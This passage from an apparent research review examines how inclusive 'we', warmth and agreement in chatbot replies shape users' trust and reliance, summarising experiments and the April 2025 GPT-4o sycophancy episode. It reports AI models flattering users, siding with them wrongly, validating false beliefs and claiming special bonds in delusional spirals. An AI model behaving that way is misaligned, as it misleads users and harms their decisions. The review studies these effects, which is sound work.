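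Overall, people who read "I" did not find the system more human-like or trustworthy, did not rate its answers as more accurate, and were no less likely to say they would check them. People who heard the voice did rate the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate.

The effects of "I" differed by topic, which the overall result does not show. "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and those about careers less accurate. When people imagined relying on a wrong answer, "I" made the risk seem lower for medication and higher for careers.

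It isn't obvious why. Perhaps "I" made people think of a pharmacist when they asked about medicine, and of a stranger with opinions when they asked about their career. The researchers tested several topics and several ratings, so some differences could have appeared by chance, but the differences in accuracy ratings were probably too strong for that. If they are real, an average across topics is a poor guide to safety, because "I" raised confidence in answers about medicine, where a mistake can do serious harm, even though the answers were no better.

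In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared four generations in a study of 1,530 adults, using the same two pronouns. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and rated its answers as less accurate. Baby Boomers were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health disorders, while the youngest group was more likely to say they would check answers about cooking. "I" again had no general effect, and the researchers found no sign that its effect differed between generations.

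These experiments are large and make a clean comparison, and they make it less likely that changing a pronoun has a big effect on trust in a machine in every setting. "I" had a clear effect in the customer service experiments, but there it referred to a human agent, and participants rated their satisfaction rather than the accuracy of an answer.

The experiments comparing "I" with "the system" don't settle how "we" affects trust, for two reasons. First, "I" refers only to the assistant, while "let's" also refers to the user. Second, participants only rated answers to questions they hadn't chosen. They didn't have to act on the answers, and saying that you would check an answer is much easier than checking it.

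### Teams that borrowed an assistant's words

People can take up an assistant's language even when they distrust it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 69 people in 20 small teams worked together over a video call on a puzzle about why some treasure chests carried various curses. Every few minutes, a recorded voice that the researchers introduced as an AI gave a clue. Half of the teams got helpful clues, and the others got useless or misleading ones. The voice sounded human for half of the teams and robotic for the other half.

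The researchers tracked whether teams switched to the assistant's names for things. One team had called the jewels "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes. After the assistant said "gems", the team said "gems" in all eight mentions before the next clue. Its second clue then contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see, and someone suggested that the clues might be meant to mislead them. A teammate answered, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master", which was the assistant's title. (The clue was in fact misleading, and the team ran out of time.)

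Across all teams, use of the assistant's names for the curses rose by about 6 percentage points after it mentioned them. The rise was about 15 points when the clues were helpful and the voice sounded human. When the clues were unhelpful, teams mostly kept their own names for the curses, but the published estimates imply that their use of the assistant's words for minor items still rose by about 11 points. That figure rests largely on the word "gems", because the assistant never mentioned the other minor item the researchers tracked.

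Most participants didn't trust the assistant, and 77% did not regard it as a member of the team. Their choice of words evidently didn't depend on trusting it or seeing it as a teammate. But people can call a jewel a "gem" without believing a clue about it. The unhelpful assistant's clues were about the curses, and it had the least influence on the words for those, so distrust may have protected the teams where it mattered.

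Riedl and colleagues also counted pronouns, but in what team members said to one another rather than in what the assistant said. When the assistant had a human-sounding voice, "we" was the most common pronoun in teams that got helpful clues and was rare in teams that got unhelpful ones. Teams with an unhelpful robotic voice seemed especially united, and the researchers suggest that these teams bonded against an obvious outsider. The evidence for this is thin. There were only five teams of each kind, and the published chart adds up the words of all five, so one talkative team could skew the totals. Like any count of "we", the chart also doesn't show whom the speakers meant.

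The other experiment shows that people can keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. Ninety-seven people answered customer complaints using a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either warm or formal, then discussed the task with an interviewer. Each time they spoke in the interview, they used on average 3.00 of the words their own version had shown them, compared with 2.79 of the words the other version had shown someone else. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

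If people pick up "gems", they might also pick up "our plan". A user who starts writing "our plan" would then be describing the work as a partnership themselves, and an assistant that copies the user's style would be more likely to keep doing so. None of these researchers tested this, and a user could repeat the phrase as loosely as the puzzle teams repeated "gems".

### An experiment on "we" and reliance

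None of the experiments above varied the use of inclusive "we" in a language model's replies and measured whether people followed its advice. The tests of shared results measured behaviour but did not vary the machine's wording. The cleanest test of wording used "I" and collected ratings. A direct test would need to vary "we" and measure behaviour. It should also show whether "we" affects people merely by naming a team or by suggesting that they and the machine share a result.

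Suppose participants answer questions about recipes and invented medicines, with advice from an assistant that is sometimes wrong. They can check the advice by opening the recipe or leaflet with one click. The medicines are invented so that nobody knows the answers beforehand or goes home with dangerous advice. The experimenter varies the assistant's wording and what participants are told about scoring.

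| Wording | Participants have their own score | Participants share a score with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is the dose for day two" | No sign of partnership | Shared result |
| "Let's look at our dose for day two" | "We" alone | "We" and a shared result |

If "we" is only a label, it should make no difference in the first column. If it works by suggesting that the result is shared, it should increase reliance in the first column but add little in the second, where people already know this. The jeans experiment of Packard and colleagues used similar logic and found that "I" stopped helping once customers knew that the salesperson cared. If "we" adds just as much in both columns, the effect has another cause, perhaps plain friendliness, which experiments on warm replies have tested more directly.

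As in the proposed lamp test, the experimenter should count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, and record who checks it. Including both recipes and medicines matters because the effect could be opposite on different topics, as it was with "I".

The same people could also take the test of perceived endorsement proposed for the pharmacy's assistant, this time with a plan to save up a week's doses and take them before a trip. The assistant would head its reply "our timetable" or "your timetable". (Everyone should learn afterwards that the plan is a bad one.)

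If each person used two assistants, one for each wording, such a study would need about 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.12 standard deviations that Basoah and colleagues found for dialect. Testing whether "we" has a different effect when the score is shared would take roughly 2,200 people if that difference were equally small. Cohn and colleagues recruited close to that number to compare "I" with "the system".

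## Experiments on warm and agreeable replies

Warmth and agreement are separate qualities in a reply. If the café owner asks whether to stake all their savings, an assistant could disagree warmly ("I can see how much this means to you, but I'd keep half of it back") or agree coldly ("The plan is viable. Proceed"). But an assistant might agree more once its developers make it friendlier, and a user might mistake a friendly tone for agreement even when the advice hasn't changed. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with replies that combine "we" with other friendly cues.

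### Training models to be warmer

People often soften hard truths to stay on good terms, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, therefore expected warmer models to contradict users less. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

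| Test | Subject | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 points on average. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worst conditions.)

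The gap in errors between the warm and original models was wider when the user stated a false belief. The researchers added sentences like "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap was 11.9 points even without a false belief. It fell to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

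The researchers also checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. The best check was "cold" training, in which three of the models learned from the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so training on rewritten replies doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The largest drops in performance from this instruction were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, when the user had stated a false belief.

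Ibrahim and colleagues list inclusive pronouns such as "we" among the features of their warm style, along with expressions of empathy, informal wording and validating language. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions, which ask for an inclusive "we" to build connection. It isn't known how much of the loss of reliability came from "we". Validating language is a more likely cause, because a model that has learned to write "you're right to feel that way" could easily go on to write "you're right".

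Researchers could easily test how "we" language and validation each affect accuracy by training one model on replies that add only "we" and "let's", and another on replies that add only validation. If the "we" model made no more mistakes than a cold one, developers could stop worrying about the pronoun's effect on accuracy. The test should use newer models, since the five in the study date from 2024 and current ones may be less affected.

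### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone asking about a quarrel with a flatmate can't look up the answer, so it is harder to notice when an assistant is wrong to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such cases with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o's verdict or the forum's. In the remaining experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the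 chatbot to treat the person's behavior either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, compared with one that didn't. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined disputes, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined disputes, "AI" or "human" label varied (801) | Real conflicts (800) |
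|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a reply that criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a reply that took their side.

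The experiments show the difference between people who received the two replies, but not which reply caused it. Part of the two-point difference in the first column could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

If people read approval into a reply that takes no side, "Here is a budget for your plan" may sound like support even without changing "your" to "our". An experiment comparing the two wordings could then find that the pronoun has no effect, even though many users in both groups wrongly believe that the assistant approves. The experiment should therefore include a reply in which the assistant openly disapproves, to show how low perceived endorsement can go.

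Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher than those who thought an AI had, although the replies were identical. But the "human" label made no significant difference to whether participants felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. So higher stated trust doesn't necessarily mean greater influence, and distrusting AI may not protect users much from its influence.

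### How agreement can feel like warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. Both had the same instructions on tone and style, and differed only in how they were told to respond to the user's views. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who got the agreeing chatbot felt more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validated (0.73), but didn't find it significantly more informative (0.07).

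Users who say an assistant is warm and understanding may therefore be reacting to its agreement. Models given the same instructions may still differ in tone, and a model that agrees with users probably sounds kinder too. Either way, researchers can't find out whether tone matters by asking users how understood they felt.

Another 500 participants had short conversations with an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeing one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

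In a three-week study with 1,364 people, users of the agreeing chatbot said they were more likely to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. These effects came from the chatbot's agreement, and the study gives no evidence that a neutral assistant would cause them by writing "let's".

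### The same verdict in a friendlier tone

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 804 people is more useful on wording because it varied tone and verdict separately. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, each dispute had one reply that sided with the participant and one that didn't. GPT-4o then rewrote both in the voice of a close friend, keeping the content the same. The friendly versions used phrases like "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", which are alliance language without a "we".

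The friendly tone did not significantly affect whether participants felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, regardless of whether the reply took their side. The experiment could have missed a small effect of tone, since the interval around the effect of agreement extends about 0.3 points each way and the one around tone is probably similar. But an effect that small would be far less than the two-point difference between the verdicts.

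The preprint's estimates imply that a friendly tone raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.4 points when the reply told people they were wrong, and lowered it by about 0.2 when the reply told them they were right. When the tone was friendly, taking the participant's side therefore added almost no trust of this kind. Perhaps criticism from a friend seems principled, while mere agreement seems like flattery. The result is fragile, though. In the final version, only the combined effect of tone and verdict was still significant after correction for multiple tests, and the figure printed for that effect is the one the preprint gave for people's wish to return.

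Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's tone is unlikely to reduce the harm from sycophancy. That seems right, since telling people they did nothing wrong does the same harm in a neutral tone. The conclusion also suggests that friendly wording is much less dangerous than bad advice.

But every reply in this experiment gave a clear verdict, so participants didn't need to guess the assistant's opinion from its tone. The experiment doesn't test replies without a verdict, such as an opening budget headed "our plan", where tone might matter much more.

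### Tenants and emergencies

Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues, in *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, had 277 people in Chicago play a tenant whose landlord had kept the deposit. Some used a legal information chatbot that wrote impersonally, in the style of "This problem can be solved". Others used one with the same legal logic that wrote in the style of "We can solve this together". This empathic chatbot also said "Let us think this through", spoke of "our situation", thanked users for their answers and told them it cared. The rest read a page of frequently asked questions. Half of all participants read a version of the story meant to make them angry, with broken heating in a Chicago winter.

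| | Trust, empathic chatbot | Trust, impersonal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Story meant to cause anger | 15.2 | 15.7 |

Each score is the sum of four ratings out of 7, so the two-point advantage in the ordinary story is roughly half a point per question. Empathic wording seems to have helped only when people were calm. An angry tenant might well be annoyed when a chatbot writes "our situation", since only the tenant's deposit is at risk. But the empathic version differed in about ten ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pronoun.

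Brunswicker and colleagues say in their introduction that empathic wording made the chatbot more helpful, but their main analysis found no significant difference. More seriously, their table and text conflict on which groups got the empathic chatbot and which got the anger-inducing story. If the labels were also mixed up in the analysis, the reported pattern of trust could be reversed.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a burning building. The chatbot used either humanlike or machine-like language. Viewers then said how much they trusted it and how likely they would be to send in a team, wait for help or do nothing. The wording had no significant effect on trust or on the intended action, and average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in every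 group.

The experiment also came close to measuring calibration. Four of the six groups learned beforehand that the chatbot was right about 75% of the time. When Kellij and Kerstholt later asked these viewers how reliable it was, their estimates averaged 70% to 73%, whichever style they had seen. Humanlike wording didn't noticeably inflate their estimates, at least when they had been given an accuracy figure, which users of real assistants seldom get.

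Watching someone else's conversation is a weak test, and viewers rated the humanlike chatbot only slightly more human than the machine-like one (3.09 versus 2.86 out of 5). They also remembered slightly fewer details from the humanlike chatbot, perhaps because the machine-like one used fewer words. In an emergency, remembering details could matter more than trusting the chatbot.

### A chatbot that said "we"

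*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, is the closest thing to a direct test of "we". Its 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss, by moving a slider from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended an answer, usually about 15 to 20 points from theirs, and argued for it. Participants could reply as often as they liked before giving a final answer.

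One version of the chatbot wrote impersonally, one wrote warmly, and one used "we", "us" and "our" to present the dilemma as something it and the participant were thinking through together. The "we" version used these words 1.86 times per 100 words, and the impersonal version almost never used them. The table shows how far participants moved towards the recommendation, with 100% meaning complete adoption. The number of words typed per person is each group's total divided by its size.

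| Chatbot | Participants | Movement towards its advice | Words typed per person | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 37 | 19% | 47 | 1 |
| Warm | 37 | 26% | 121 | 3 |
| "We" | 34 | 14% | 50 | 1 |

The differences in movement weren't statistically significant. A standard calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval for the effect of "we", compared with impersonal wording, of 19 points less movement to 8 points more. A large increase in following advice therefore looks unlikely in this setting, though a modest one is still possible.

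Participants also didn't feel much of a partnership. When asked whether they and the chatbot had faced the situation together, they answered 3.60 out of 7 on average after the "we" version and 3.58 after the impersonal one. Oleksa treats this as a failed manipulation, because the wording didn't produce the feeling the thesis was meant to study the effects of. The result is still useful to someone deciding how an assistant should write, since it fits the idea that people hear "we" as a set phrase, even when the chatbot says it constantly. However, participants answered the question only after all four dilemmas, when they may have forgotten the wording.

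The dilemmas were also about strangers, so participants had no plan of their own for the chatbot to join. The thesis therefore can't show how "our plan" affects someone with savings at stake. The figures for changes in participants' answers leave out the 47 of 432 judgments in which the chatbot's recommendation matched the participant's first answer, so they can't show how "we" affects people when a chatbot agrees with them.

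In an earlier pilot, the chatbot never changed its position, and participants moved away from its recommendation in about 27% of trials. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." Another complained that it tried to seem agreeable but left them to make all the concessions. Oleksa then allowed the chatbot to concede a little when someone raised a new point. People who hear "let's think this through" may reasonably expect that their thinking could change the answer.

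Warmth may influence people more when they are unsure. Among participants with low confidence in their first answers, those with the warm chatbot moved their answers 28% of the way to its advice, compared with 11% for the impersonal one. This was one of about sixteen comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. It still deserves a proper test, because unsure users probably have the most trouble spotting bad advice.

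### Following right and wrong advice

None of these experiments scored people's answers against known facts, but the one that varied tone and verdict comes close to doing so. If the forum's judgment counts as correct, replies that criticised the participant gave correct advice and replies that took their side gave wrong advice. The friendly tone did not make either kind of advice significantly more persuasive.

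| Outcome | Friendlier wording, same content | More agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | No clear change in rated quality (Cheng and colleagues) or helpfulness (Brunswicker and colleagues) | Higher rated quality (Cheng and colleagues); chosen by most users (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Stated trust | No clear change (Kellij and Kerstholt); higher only without induced anger (Brunswicker and colleagues) | Higher (Cheng and colleagues) |
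| Following right advice | No clear change (Cheng and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Following wrong advice | No clear change (Cheng and colleagues) | Judgments closer to the wrong verdict (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Following advice with no right answer | No clear change (Oleksa) | Stronger intention to act on it (Ibrahim and colleagues) |

The rows on right and wrong advice come from a single experiment, in which people imagined a dispute and said what they would do. A forum's verdict on a family quarrel is also less certain than the dose on a medicine leaflet.

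Warmth can harm users even if it doesn't make them more likely to follow advice. If a user follows an assistant's advice half the time regardless of tone, and warmth training makes the assistant wrong 7.43 percentage points more often, the user's accuracy falls by about 3.7 points. This assumes, as before, that the user's own mistakes are independent of the assistant's. A developer who tested only whether friendly wording makes people more trusting would miss this loss of accuracy.

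### Getting people to talk

The best argument for warmth is that an assistant can't help with a problem the user hasn't told it about. Someone who asks how to sleep better may not mention at first that they drink every night. A kind reply might prompt them to say so, or keep them talking long enough for the conversation to become useful.

The thesis gives this some support, because participants typed more than twice as much to the warm chatbot as to the impersonal one and took significantly more turns. But they were discussing strangers' dilemmas, so the result shows that they were willing to talk more, not that they would confide more. Nor does the thesis show that "we" in particular has this effect, since people typed about as little to the "we" chatbot as to the impersonal one. Brunswicker and colleagues suggest that phrases like "Let us think this through" lead users to disclose more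 sensitive information, but they didn't measure disclosure.

Evidence that warmth helps people persist comes mainly from other settings, such as therapy. Some of the therapy research attributed the benefit of a good alliance to patients doing more of their exercises, and a warm assistant might likewise help someone stick to a tedious exercise plan. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they didn't feel better understood by other people over that time, so the benefit seems to have been limited to the chat.

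In the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warm models lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness. An assistant that coaxes a sad user into confiding may then be more likely to get that user's next question wrong.

A model can be warm without agreeing with the user. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote friendly replies that told people they were in the wrong, at least when it had instructions about which verdict to give. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would work. Researchers could test it by training one model on Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewrites and another on therapists' replies that kindly contradict a client. They could then give both models a message used in the warmth study, from a user who is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat.

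## What deployed assistants say

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how the chatbot would write, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT or Claude writes "let's" to an ordinary user, or what usually comes before and after it. Other researchers have recorded what assistants write by running simulated conversations, collecting published examples, counting words in essays and reading the chat logs of people who reported harm. They were mostly looking for something broader than inclusive "we", so their records give only a rough idea of how often assistants use it.

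### Simulated conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, a test of how often assistants behave as if they were human. The test covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have inner states such as emotions, claims to have a body, and relationship-building. The last group consists of empathy, validation, relatability (claiming feelings or experiences like the user's) and open references to a friendship or romance with the user.

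The researchers wrote 120 opening questions meant to draw out such behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They adapted each one to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout, which gave 960 openings. A language model played the user, and each conversation ran for five turns, so every assistant wrote 4,800 replies. The four assistants, all from 2024, were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three models judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. The researchers identified the other behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, by searching for the words.

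The four assistants behaved much alike. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that each appeared in more than half of every assistant's replies.

The pronoun result provides little evidence about alliance language, because the search counted "we", "us" and "our" together with "I", "me" and "my", and the published results don't separate them. The search also left out "let's". A further test suggests that the count doesn't track warmth either. GPT-4o used slightly more first-person pronouns when the simulated user was sceptical and argumentative than when the user wanted emotional support, perhaps because it was defending or correcting itself.

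The validation result is more relevant to perceived endorsement, but the definition covers affirming the user's "opinions, feelings, and experiences". It therefore includes both "It makes sense that you're nervous about the café", which affirms a feeling, and "you're right that the café will pay for itself", which endorses a claim. As a result, the figure doesn't show how often the assistants agreed with users' claims. The benchmark may also miss partnership language such as "We're a team on this", which doesn't claim friendship, romance or a similar experience.

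For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test of only one reply would miss a lot, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. These later appearances don't necessarily mean that assistants become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. A behaviour with a steady 10% chance of appearing in each reply would first appear after the opening turn in about 76% of the five-turn conversations that contained it.

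The researchers also found that a humanlike reply was more likely to follow another humanlike reply. One such reply may encourage the next, but the topic could also explain the pattern, since a chat about friendship probably prompts humanlike replies throughout.

To check that the benchmark measures something people notice, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the first version as more humanlike (4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.25). The instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the result doesn't show what pronouns contributed. The researchers also didn't measure trust or reliance.

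*Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people disclose things to AI over a conversation, reuses the 13 judged behaviours but leaves out the pronouns, so it doesn't fill the gap. The published AnthroBench profiles cover 2024 models, and later models may well write differently.

### Three kinds of "we" in a taxonomy

DeVrio and colleagues, whose examples include Pi's "We all have moments", collected 395 chatbot replies from 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts in which someone had called a chatbot humanlike or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each reply. The team added sources ten at a time until it found no new types of expression, ending with 19.

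"We" appears under several of them:

| Type of expression | Example | What "we" or "us" does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-comparison | Google's LaMDA wrote that language "is what makes us different than other animals" | Counts the assistant among humans |
| Relationships | The AI companion Friend wrote "well at least we're outside!" | Puts the assistant and the user in the same situation |
| Agreeableness | LaMDA wrote "I think we are more or less on the same page" | States agreement |

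Only LaMDA's "on the same page" is an outright endorsement. None of the 19 types is specifically about working together. "Let's draw up the opening budget" would probably go under relationships, although it expresses no shared feeling or tie beyond the task.

The researchers list 16 of the 50 sources as using "we" to group the user with the machine. This share can't be used to estimate how common the usage is, because people post screenshots of replies that are strange or upsetting, and hardly anyone would post an ordinary one such as "let's check the units".

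### Counts in essays and support messages

Word counts from other kinds of writing suggest that models use "we" less than people do. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) compared 145 argumentative essays by GPT-4 with 145 by British students on the same topics, such as transport and fox hunting. Jiang and Hyland searched the essays for about 100 ways of drawing the reader in, and read each instance to check that it addressed the reader.

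ChatGPT used these devices 5.4 times per 1,000 words, compared with 17 times for the students. Its essays contained 6 questions in total, and the students' contained 134. "Let's" and "let us" never appeared in ChatGPT's essays and were rare in the students'.

*When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compares messages that caregivers got from peers in online communities with messages from models prompted to write like peers. The researchers counted words with LIWC, so the figures include every "we", whoever it refers to.

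| Writing | "We" words per 1,000 words, people | "We" words per 1,000 words, models |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 9.2 | 2.1 (GPT-4) |
| Support for caregivers | 8 | 1 (Llama), 0.3 (GPT), 0.2 (MedGemma) |

The students' figure may be too high, because the paper's tables give two different totals for the students' references to readers (499 and 799). If the lower total is right and "we" made up the same share of it, the students' rate was about 5.8, still nearly three times ChatGPT's.

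The essays are an odd test for other reasons. Some of the students write about the Channel Tunnel as unfinished, and it opened in 1994, so the model is being compared with an earlier generation of students. Jiang and Hyland also told the model that it was "competent in academic writing", which may have made it more formal. The model's "we" tended to mean society at large, as in "As we navigate this digital social landscape".

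The gap in the caregiver messages probably exists because a model has no family to mention. A daughter who writes "we moved Mum downstairs" means herself and her family. The lower count of "we" there may only reflect fewer replies that invent relatives.

Models also remove pronouns when they revise people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models, including GPT-5-mini, cut pronouns of all kinds by roughly 40% to 60% when revising essays, and by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. An assistant asked to polish a letter may therefore remove some of the user's uses of "we", even if its own reply includes alliance language such as "Let's tighten this up".

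The role a model plays also seems to affect how often it says "we". *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) studied pairs of model-played characters of unequal status working on a task together. In most of the models, the higher-status character said "we" more and "I" less, a pattern also found in people. If this holds outside role-play, a company that tells its assistant to act as a senior consultant might get more "we" without asking for it. Users could take that "we" as a sign of authority more than friendship, as when a doctor says "we" on behalf of a medical team.

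None of these counts covers an assistant helping a user with the user's own plan, which is where "let's" and "our plan" would mostly occur. A researcher could measure this by taking a random sample of ordinary conversations, sorting each "we" by whom it refers to, and noting whether the user or the assistant said it first. Companies that run assistants have the conversations, and although users' privacy is a good reason not to share the text with outsiders, they could publish the totals.

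### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known change in an assistant's manner, which came from an update that the company withdrew within days. The update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, rolled out to users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

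OpenAI says that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same episode, OpenAI puts the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

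People rate a reply long before they know whether its advice was good. A café owner might give "our plan is solid" a thumbs-up in April and run out of money in November, and the rating would not change. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and now calls that the wrong decision.

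The testers apparently noticed the change in tone before the agreement. Tone shows up in any single reply, while agreement is harder to spot unless the tester knows that the user is wrong. A sudden rise in friendliness may therefore be a useful warning that a model has also become more likely to agree with users, even if the friendly words do little harm themselves. In the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, models trained to be warmer also became more likely to agree with users.

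The episode shows how alliance language could spread without anyone choosing it. If users press thumbs-up slightly more often after replies that say "let's", training on those ratings will produce more "let's", whether or not it helps them. However, OpenAI's account doesn't mention "we" or partnership, so the episode isn't evidence about either.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Claims of partnership appear in the chat logs of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 such people, whose logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is known, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers use "delusional spiral" to mean a long exchange in which the user's false beliefs grow, often with the chatbot's encouragement. About half of the logs involved homemade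 scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light.

A language model labelled every message using 28 codes. One code marks messages in which the chatbot explicitly refers to a non-romantic relationship, partnership or ongoing connection with the user. Another marks claims to a special bond that others lack, such as "I'm the only one who gets you". Three of the researchers checked the labels by reading 20 messages for each code without knowing how the model had labelled them.

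| What the chatbot did | Messages labelled | Average share of its messages per person | Labels that most readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 134,628 | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Called the user or their ideas hugely important | 75,450 | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Referred to a partnership or connection | 21,580 | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Claimed a unique connection | 19,940 | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

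The partnership figure is close to useless. The readers confirmed only one of the six labels they checked, and the model missed two other messages that most readers would have included. One wrongly labelled message included the line "Roger that, Commander Data." All three readers agreed on only 10 of the 20 messages. Researchers who know the codebook disagree about whether a message claims a partnership, so users presumably do too. The unique connection figure is more believable, though 20 messages is a small sample.

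The codebook excludes an ordinary "we", so even a perfect count would leave out most alliance language. A message that addresses the user as "co-author" counts, but "now we have a chance to explore it further" doesn't, because the "we" there doesn't clearly show a relationship.

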